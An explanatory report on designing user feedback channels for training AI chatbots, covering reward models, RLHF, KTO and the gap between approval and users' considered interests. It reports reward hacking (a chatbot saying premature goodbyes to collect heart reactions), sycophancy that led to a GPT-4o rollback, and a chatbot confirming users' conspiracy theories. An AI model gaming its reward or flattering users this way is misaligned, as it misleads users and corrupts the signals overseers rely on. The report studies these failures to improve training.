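# Designing User Feedback Channels for Model Training Beyond Thumbs Up and Thumbs Down

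## How user feedback becomes a training signal

User feedback is information that users give, knowingly or not, about how well an AI chatbot served them. Companies use it to train later versions, choose between candidate versions and find faults. The most familiar way to collect it is the pair of thumb icons under each answer. A product can also show two answers and ask which is better, invite a written comment, log what the user does next, or send a survey weeks later. These ways of collecting users' reactions are called feedback channels. They record different things, and data that is harmless when used for one purpose can do damage when used for another.

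### One question, five channels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. The new job pays 15% more, the commute is an hour each way, and the employer wants a reply by Friday. The chatbot writes three encouraging paragraphs and recommends accepting.

The user, relieved, presses thumbs up. This is a binary rating of one answer or conversation, and it doesn't record the user's reason. The advice may have been sound, or the user may have just wanted to hear yes.

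The product could instead have shown a second answer beside the first, one that advised asking for another week and for the remote-work policy in writing. Picking one of the two is a pairwise choice. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

A comment box would let the same user give more detail, such as "You never asked whether my present employer would match the offer." Free text given on request is a written critique. Users also complain unprompted during the conversation, for example by typing "I said an hour each way, not an hour in total." This in-conversation correction is a by-product, since the user wrote it to get a better answer, not to grade the last one.

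Companies also read users' behavioral signals as feedback. These are actions that users take for their own purposes, as when our job-seeker asks for a draft acceptance letter, copies it, and returns the next evening. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on a small language model that learns from its users on the job, notes that actions "carry no courtesy", since a customer who politely gives up still buys nothing. But actions need interpreting, because the job-seeker may never have sent the letter and may have returned with second thoughts.

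A follow-up survey three weeks after a conversation can ask whether the user took the job and would want the same advice again. By then the user may know how the job affects their daily life. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a similar study at the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 UK residents talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately and answered further questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed careers, 64.8% reported following the advice. Yet at follow-up, people who had received personal advice reported no better well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Participants reported their own compliance, which is a weakness, but a thumbs up or down at the end of the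 conversation could not have captured whether they later followed the advice or how they felt weeks afterward.

### From a reaction to the model's weights

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first set the weights by training on a vast body of text, then adjust them in post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

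Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Trainers show the model prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more likely. People or existing models write the answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The method needs a complete answer to imitate, but a thumbs down on the job advice only marks that advice as bad.

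Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to learn from verdicts. Lambert describes it as one part of post-training today, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics. No program can check whether somebody should take a job, so the training signal for such questions has to come from human judgment, either directly or through a model that imitates it.

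*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from user feedback to training signal for Meta's AI chatbot, where users can react to an answer with a heart emoji, called "Love".

The product first stores the conversation, the answer and the user's reaction in a log. A thumbs up or down can make more data available for training than the user expects. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training.

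Han and colleagues then labeled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about 0.1% of messages had a heart, so they assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. The answers labeled 0 include some that users disliked, some that they liked well enough, and a great many that nobody thought about rating.

With these labels the team trained a reward model, which is a model trained to predict a human judgment, whose score then serves to train or select another model. Theirs was a small language model with its usual output layer replaced by one that returns a single number p, the estimated chance of a heart given up to ten turns of conversation and the answer. For an example with label s, training reduces the loss

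−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

which is large when the model is confident and wrong. Because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training set than in life, p overstates the real chance, and its value lies in comparing answers. Pairwise choices need a different loss, usually one from the Bradley-Terry model, but they too end in a score for each answer. The gain is coverage. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, while the reward model can score every answer, including answers that no user has seen.

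Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Written compactly, training looks for the weights that maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the second term, a penalty of adjustable strength β, discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Han and colleagues sampled four answers at a time and ran about 10,000 update steps. They also kept two other reward models in play, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In live tests the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% over a version with no weight on hearts. In absolute terms the larger gain took the rate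 from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%.

The thumbs up on the job advice affects the chatbot only indirectly. It slightly changes the reward model, which then grades answers to thousands of other people's questions, so the reward model's mistakes affect those grades too.

Training on feedback changes the chatbot, so a company has to keep collecting feedback to keep its reward model up to date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the reward models, trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024, picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on that month's data but only 57.2% on the next month's, where guessing gives 50%.

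### Four uses of the same feedback

Reinforcement learning makes feedback a reward to maximize, which is the most dangerous way to use it because the model learns whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps the user. A version of Meta's chatbot trained with a heavier weight on hearts began saying goodbye in conversations that had not ended, because users often leave a heart on a farewell. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward in a GPT-4o update, then rolled the update back in April 2025 because the model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

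A gentler option is to use feedback to filter or rank training examples. Nie and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which they generated several answers to each prompt, scored them, and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. They then used the answers they kept for supervised fine-tuning. The scores included predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team decided against using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question. The predictor therefore scores long answers higher than questions, so a chatbot that began by asking our job-seeker about remote work would get a lower score.

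How much protection a filter gives depends on how heavily it selects. The reinforcement learning in the heart experiment worked by repeatedly picking the best of four answers, and a filter that runs often enough on the model's own output will push the model in the same direction. The effect stays mild when the selection is modest and the filtered answers are mixed with other training data.

Companies can also use feedback to test a model before launch, without changing its weights. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their reactions with those of a group on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns; Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week. A company can even use a reward model's predictions in place of users' reactions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues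 found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts and the actual change in hearts. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, and reactions to a model with such training are harder to predict. A test can also miss problems when it uses the same signal as training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on thumbs will learn to flatter, and a test based on thumbs will count that as an improvement.

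Finally, people can read the complaints. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google and had a language model rate the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, mainly to find conversations worth a closer look. The automatic label matched the human one in 75% of the cases checked. That error rate would be worrying in a reward, but here a false alarm only wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, and there is no score for a model to exploit. The risk is that readers may mistake the loudest users for typical ones.

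### What users know and what annotators know

The job-seeker is a user, someone using the product for their own purposes. But much of the data used to train reward models comes from annotators, who are paid to judge outputs under guidelines. Companies usually buy this work from specialist vendors. Lambert gives an example contract of about $500,000, which is small for the industry, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks.

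An annotator judging the job advice has written criteria, paid time to check the facts, and no stake in the answer. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, since the asker may prefer agreement. A company can also buy several opinions on the same answer, while a private conversation has only one user to ask. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers for how engaging they were. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but barely moved it from 59% when the test used one annotator's label per pair, because single judgments were too noisy to show the improvement.

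An annotator sees only the transcript, which leaves out the user's sick parent, dull job or hope behind the question, and outsiders are poor at guessing such things. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels for 27 emotions with what the writers of the posts said they had felt. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders judge qualities such as satisfaction and trust from transcripts, and concluded that a single annotator is not a sound basis for evaluation. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), a purpose-built chatbot scored better on automatic metrics, but the caregivers who talked to it about their own troubles rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies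 too practical.

Users can't judge every response reliably either. *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and someone asking for advice often can't. The reward model trained on heart reactions was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave correct refusals low scores because users seldom give a refusal a heart. Meta relied on annotators' safety judgments to counter that. Neither the user nor the annotator knows on the day of the conversation how the user's task will turn out.

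### The channels side by side

Users give less feedback when giving it takes more effort. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in ordinary follow-up messages because asking for it can disrupt the user. In the Google study, developers used the thumbs on 0.6% of turns, while about 8% of interactions contained readable sentiment, most of it negative. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of unsolicited feedback from a million conversations.

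| Channel | Content | Usual volume | Delay | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | One bit on one answer or conversation, without a reason | Very low: 0.6% of turns (Nam and colleagues); hearts on about 0.1% of messages (Han and colleagues) | Seconds | A tap or two |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better, not whether either is good | Depends on how often the company shows two answers and how many users choose | Seconds | Reading two answers, then one click |
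| Written critique or in-conversation correction | What was wrong or right, in the user's words | Low on request; higher unprompted, with over 170,000 pieces from a million conversations (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Seconds to minutes | A sentence or more for a critique; nothing extra for a correction |
| Behavioral signal | What the user did next, without the motive | Nearly every interaction | Seconds for a copied answer, days or weeks for a return visit | None |
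| Follow-up survey | A later opinion, possibly with knowledge of the outcome | Limited to users whom the company contacts and who reply; about 95% returned in a recruited study sample (Luettgau and colleagues) | Hours to weeks | Recalling the conversation and answering questions |

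## What it means for feedback to track a user's considered interests

This report compares these channels by how well they track the user's considered interests, meaning what the user would endorse after reflection, with relevant information about outcomes and without manipulation. None of the channels records these interests directly. Reflection removes the effects of haste and passing moods. Information corrects factual mistakes, including mistakes about what happened after the user acted on the answer. Ruling out manipulation excludes approval that the chatbot won through flattery, pressure or concealment. The user is judging the advice rather than the luck that followed, so a job-seeker who took a sensible risk and lost may still think the advice was right.

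The idea of considered interests comes from philosophy, where desire theories of well-being hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it fulfills their desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that people can get what they actually desire and be worse off, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of an orphan who grew up training to be a monk. Offered work as a cook or a gardener, he stays in the monastery because he has no conception of any other life. He may be choosing the worse life for himself, however long he reflects.

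### Five easier things to measure

Momentary approval is how a user feels about an answer when they read it. The job-seeker who wanted to hear yes approves of encouraging advice, but would withdraw that approval after learning that the new employer breaks its promises about remote work.

Engagement covers actions such as replies and time spent. It rises if a chatbot gives half an answer and a job-seeker has to ask four more questions. Retention is whether the user comes back over a set period, and it can fall as engagement rises. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks but makes users trust the recommender less. Retention can mislead too, because users may stop returning once their problem is solved, or keep returning because they can no longer make decisions alone.

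A stated preference is what the user says they want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. She states both preferences sincerely, and the assistant can't satisfy both.

Measured well-being usually means a self-report of mood or of life satisfaction, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes as an overall judgment about how well one's life is going. A single conversation rarely changes it much, while outside events often do. It can also be high for reasons the person would reject. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that it isn't real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, even though people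 inside the machine would score very high on a mood survey.

### The two-selves model

Engagement can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

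In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, that item makes the user go on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

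A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v̄ − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. The expected value S and length T of a session are

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

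T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if S would be negative. With W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5, raising p has these effects:

| p | Items consumed (T) | Value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that watched only session length would see engagement triple and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when only p varies, the longest sessions leave the user with no net value.

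Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.8, the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The user again consumes five items on average, but the session is worth 10 instead of 1. The company can't distinguish between these two products by average session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, there are two possible reasons. Either the engaging content more often tempts users to continue on impulse, or it holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If little of the content is habit-forming and all of it has similar value, maximizing engagement does users little harm. A company can look for clues about which situation it is in. For example, if sessions grow longer while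 fewer people open the product, the content is probably tempting users to continue on impulse more often.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones and assumes that this self can correctly estimate what a visit is worth. It therefore explains weak self-control but doesn't account for users' ignorance, which matters a great deal when people ask a chatbot for advice.

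### Four hard cases

A user describes a mole that has changed shape and hopes to hear that it is nothing. The chatbot replies that it could be melanoma and that a doctor should look at it this week. The user presses thumbs down, closes the app and sleeps badly, so approval, engagement and measured well-being all fall. On reflection the user would almost certainly endorse the answer, even if the mole turned out to be harmless, because the symptoms justified getting it checked. It is harder to judge what a user would endorse when nobody can act on the news, such as a high genetic risk of an untreatable disease. Some people would prefer not to know, and asking whether they are glad they were told requires telling them first. The best evidence in these cases is what the user said beforehand about wanting to know.

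Users may also approve of a message the model drafts and then regret sending it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to find conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They searched 1.5 million conversations and a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. In some, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending them. Rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's actions got thumbs up more often than average. Those in which the user had apparently acted, and often regretted it ("it wasn't me"), got thumbs up much less often. The classifier looked partly for expressions of regret, so it was bound to find unhappy users, but the contrast fits the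 idea that a rating given before the message is sent doesn't capture how sending it turns out for the user. Regret can also be a poor guide to a user's considered interests, since someone who ends a bad relationship by text may regret it that evening and be glad of it a year later.

The most troubling case for anyone who relies on feedback is a false belief that the user never discovers. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and who apparently acted on them by filing documents, ending relationships or moving house. Most of these users kept their beliefs. Their conversations got thumbs up more often than average, and they might well give the same praise in a survey a year later. Reflection alone doesn't help, because a person who reasons carefully from a false premise only becomes surer of the conclusion, so the definition also requires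 information. These users can't supply that information themselves, so however well the company designs its questions to users, it needs somebody else to check the facts.

Finally, a user may endorse a companion and also depend on it. Some users in the same data treated Claude as a spouse, with a name and anniversary dates, and told it that nobody else understood them. Among conversations with marked dependence, about a quarter of the patterns the team identified involved people who had lost their other sources of support. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference or attachment as harmful in itself, and a housebound person with few visitors may have good reasons to value such a companion.

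Derek Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy at no cost. Each dose fulfills a desire, yet most people would not want such a life. By the same test, the companion serves its user's considered interests if they want a life organized around it, knowing what it does to their sleep, money and friendships. The exception is when the companion itself produced that endorsement, for example by disparaging their friends.

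### The argument for aiming at considered interests

The case for making considered interests the aim of training has four premises:

1. Training moves a model toward whatever raises its reward.
2. Approval, engagement and the other easy measures sometimes rise when considered interests suffer, and a model can learn to produce those situations.
3. When a user's momentary reaction conflicts with their considered judgment, the considered judgment is the better guide to what serves them.
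4. Developers can get some evidence of considered judgments, even if it is patchy.

It follows that developers should aim at considered interests and treat every feedback channel as evidence about them.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the chatbot that learned to say goodbye to collect hearts is a small example of it. For the second, the thumbs data from Claude shows that the opportunity exists, but not that every training method leads a model to exploit it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick from larger and larger sets of answers. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the sets grew. So the reward model didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference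 for such answers, but it did little to reduce them either.

The third premise rests on why a user's approval matters. Apart from its commercial value, approval matters mainly as evidence that the answer was good for the user, and it is poor evidence of that if they would withdraw it on learning more. The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and its strength varies by channel.

This conclusion covers only how a model should serve its user. Even after full reflection, a user might endorse a message that deceives someone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that each AI system should follow norms that people agree on for it, rather than aggregated preferences. A developer can judge a model's service by the user's considered interests and still need such norms to limit what the model may do to others.

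### Is this paternalism, and is there a fact to find?

Critics may object that this lets a company overrule its users by claiming to know what they would want on reflection. Part of the answer is that the standard is the user's own. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the ends by which we judge a life must not be alien to the person living it. Also, having a view about what is good for someone doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can hold a very demanding theory of well-being and still oppose all paternalistic interference. For example, a chatbot can tell a user that a draft doesn't sound like them and still provide it as requested.

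Tracking what users would endorse is a good aim, but the company has to estimate it, and its own values can influence the estimate. Training on thumbs ratings doesn't avoid this problem, because the company is still choosing to serve users' immediate reactions over their later judgment. The best safeguard is to base the estimate on what users themselves say later, when they know more, rather than on the company's idea of a good life.

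A deeper objection is that there may be no considered interests to estimate. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that identifying a person's well-being with the preferences they would have if fully informed is unworkable. To compare the monastery with the kitchen, the orphan monk would have to know both lives from experience. By then he would be a different man, and his preferences might depend on which life he had tried first. Even full information may not be enough. John Rawls imagined a person whose overriding aim is to count blades of grass, and that person could keep this aim however many facts he learned.

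Judging feedback usually means deciding which of two answers, say about a job offer, served the user better, rather than ranking whole lives. The missing facts are modest, such as whether the present employer would have matched the salary, and different reasonable ways of informing the user will often lead to the same verdict. Where they don't, the accurate label is "no clear preference", and developers can leave the example out of training. This approach works less well for AI companions and long courses of advice, where the choice of answer shapes the person who later judges it.

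### When the AI changes the preferences

Carroll and colleagues formalize this last problem. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including beliefs, moods and preferences, and R_θ for how the person in that state scores an action. An AI's action can change θ, and therefore how the person scores later actions.

Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first scores the conspiracy content at −100. After seeing it he scores more of the same at +100. Over two steps the total is zero, and from the third step on it is positive, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. The original Bob wants the system never to do this, and the converted Bob wants it always to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose score counts, and find a flaw in each:

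| Rule | Preferences that count | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
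| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, with a ban on influence | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

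Considered interests are a kind of privileged reward, so they have the same flaw. Hindsight ratings, which users give once they know how things turned out, are close to final reward. If Bob had been converted, he would rate his conversion highly.

The condition about manipulation is meant to exclude Bob's later approval, but applying it takes human judgment. Carroll and colleagues show that the same equations can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the scenario they represent. A formula based only on preferences therefore can't distinguish a good teacher from a propagandist. People have to examine how the AI influenced the user, including whether it hid facts or used flattery.

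Unambiguous desirability offers a cautious fallback. It accepts an AI's behavior only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI at all:

expected value under R_θ with the AI ≥ expected value under R_θ without it, for every θ.

A looser version is practical for feedback. A company can ask users what they want before a long series of conversations, ask again afterward, and give the most weight to behavior they endorse both times. Where the two answers conflict, the case needs human judgment. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

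### Five tests for a channel

Validity is how closely a channel's feedback matches users' considered interests. Nobody can observe those interests directly, so checking validity requires comparing the feedback with better evidence, such as the later judgments of users who know the outcome, along with independent fact-checking for beliefs they haven't questioned. Consistent errors do more damage than random ones because collecting more ratings averages out careless taps but not a widespread liking for flattery.

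Coverage is the range of users, topics and situations from which a channel collects any feedback. Ratings may miss a user who gives up in disgust. Delay is the time between the answer and the feedback. Companies prefer a short delay because late feedback may be about a model they have already replaced, but the job-seeker can't say what a commute is like until they have made it.

Information content is how much a developer can learn from a verdict about what to change. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, and only when both verdicts are equally common. A heart that appears on one message in a thousand carries about 0.01 bits per message, even if its absence counts as a no. A written complaint can identify the fault, such as the chatbot never asking about a counteroffer.

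Resistance to gaming is how well a channel's validity holds up once a model trains on it or people try to manipulate it. In the two-selves model, session length is a reasonable guide to value while p is zero, but not once the company selects for long sessions and finds content that raises p. Agreement on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show whether a channel resists gaming. To find out, developers have to train a model on the signal and measure validity again.

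## Thumbs ratings and emoji reactions

A thumbs rating records whether the user approved or disapproved, which helps developers count failures but gives them little guidance on what to change.

### What one bit leaves out

Users press thumbs down for many reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason for the thumbs down | What the developer should change |
|---|---|
| The answer gave the wrong notice period for leaving a job | The facts, perhaps by having the model look them up |
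| The tone was condescending | The style, with the same content |
| The answer took 40 seconds to arrive | The servers |
| The model refused a dangerous request | Nothing, except perhaps the wording of the refusal |
| The model said, correctly, that a mole could be melanoma | Nothing of substance |

A training algorithm treats all five alike and makes each answer less likely. That is roughly right for the wrong notice period, though the update also discourages whatever was good in that answer. The label on the slow answer is noise, unless longer answers take longer to arrive, in which case the model learns to be brief. The update makes the model worse in the cases of the refusal and the mole.

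A reader can often tell these cases apart from written feedback, but not from a thumb alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives its annotators guidelines for doing so. Complaints about incorrect math, broken code or dangerous advice count as relevant to everyone. "Make it shorter" counts as a personal preference, because applying it could make the answer worse for other users.

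Large numbers of ratings reveal some of the reasons users didn't give. If many users press thumbs down after condescending answers, a reward model will learn to give such answers low scores, because it is trained on the conversation as well as the label. But it can only learn differences that show in the text. A confident false answer can look the same as a confident true one, and users may dislike a frightening diagnosis whether or not it is correct. More ratings don't solve this, because many users didn't know which answers were true.

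### Two ways to train on unpaired labels

Thumbs data is unpaired, meaning each record has one prompt, one answer and one verdict, with no second answer for comparison. One way to use it is to train a classifier as a reward model by minimizing the cross-entropy loss given earlier, as Meta did with hearts.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labeled answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of annotators' choices, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The labels still came from annotators who had compared two answers, so the experiment measures the effect of losing the pairs but not the effect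 of noise in real thumbs ratings.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that trains the chatbot directly from labels of "desirable" and "undesirable", without a separate reward model. The method borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people compare each outcome with a reference point, become less sensitive to changes the further the outcome lies from that point, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

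Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model, which stays fixed. Then

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would itself give, a standard measure of how far it has drifted from the starting model. Each labeled answer has a value

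v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable,

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of example. Training minimizes the average of λ − v, using the λ that belongs to each example's label.

Training therefore raises r for answers with a thumbs up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs down, both relative to z₀. A model could raise r crudely by drifting toward anything that resembles a popular answer, but that drift also raises z₀, so the value doesn't improve. To improve it, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

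KTO and cross-entropy differ most on labels that look like mistakes, such as a thumbs up on an answer to which the model has come to assign a very low probability. If β(r − z₀) = −5 for that answer, the cross-entropy loss, −log σ, pushes the model toward it with strength 1 − σ(−5), or about 0.993. Under KTO the strength is σ(−5) × (1 − σ(−5)), or about 0.007, so the push is roughly 150 times weaker. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows formally that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression that reduces the influence of some examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with the logarithmic one, the model's accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

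Damping protects a model from careless taps, but a rare, correct label can look the same as a careless one. If only one user notices a dangerous dose in an answer the model strongly favors, that user's thumbs down has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of ignoring examples that are hard to learn but important, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

Thumbs data is usually lopsided, but KTO's weights can compensate. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. In the Claude data described below, users gave about four thumbs up for every thumbs down, so with λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between about 2.7 and 4. Hearts are harder to use because they have no opposite. A developer who labeled every message without a heart as undesirable would discourage about a thousand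 mostly acceptable answers for each one encouraged, and changing the weights would not correct those labels. The recommended range also gives gains slightly more weight than losses, so despite its name, KTO normally leaves out loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving losses more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the team discarded 90% of the desirable examples. In a stricter test, the team kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. The labels in these experiments came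 from splitting up existing comparisons, so the results show that a model can learn well from good binary labels, but not whether users' thumbs ratings are good labels.

KTO also tends to follow the majority preference when users disagree. If 60% of users like a flattering answer and 40% dislike it, training with equal weights favors flattery. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make users' preferences more uniform over time, since the models people use shape what they like.

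### What Meta gained and lost by rewarding hearts

The heart experiment at Meta is the clearest public test of a binary rating as a reward. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
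| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety-test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the gains amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts on a base of about 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 19%. This interval assumes that prompts are independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

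Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as falling by about 4% and 16%, but the score has no natural zero, so percentages of it mean little. The score is more useful as a prediction of annotators' choices. If it keeps the usual scale for reward models trained on pairs, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the heavily weighted version's about 56% of the time. That is a noticeable loss for a gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. The rate of unsafe answers also rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

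Most of the visible change was in the chatbot's manner, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The length of its answers barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline offered to listen and asked "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply dropped the question and added encouragement and a list of resources. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

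The needless farewells are consistent with the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. In one example, the chatbot said goodbye every time a user typed gibberish. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts used for hearts, a premature goodbye lost no points for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is also high.

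Some of the gain may be worth having, since many users might prefer a warmer manner even on reflection. The experiment can't distinguish that benefit from the effect of the farewells and missing questions, because it counted hearts in both cases. The reward model's record doesn't settle the matter either. The correlation of 0.95 mentioned earlier shows that it predicts hearts well, though with only ten versions the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99. For the two versions trained on hearts, the predicted rate rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual rate rose by 9.7% and 28%. Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but a model that exploits errors in its reward model would produce gaps in the same direction.

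### Four biases and a failed version

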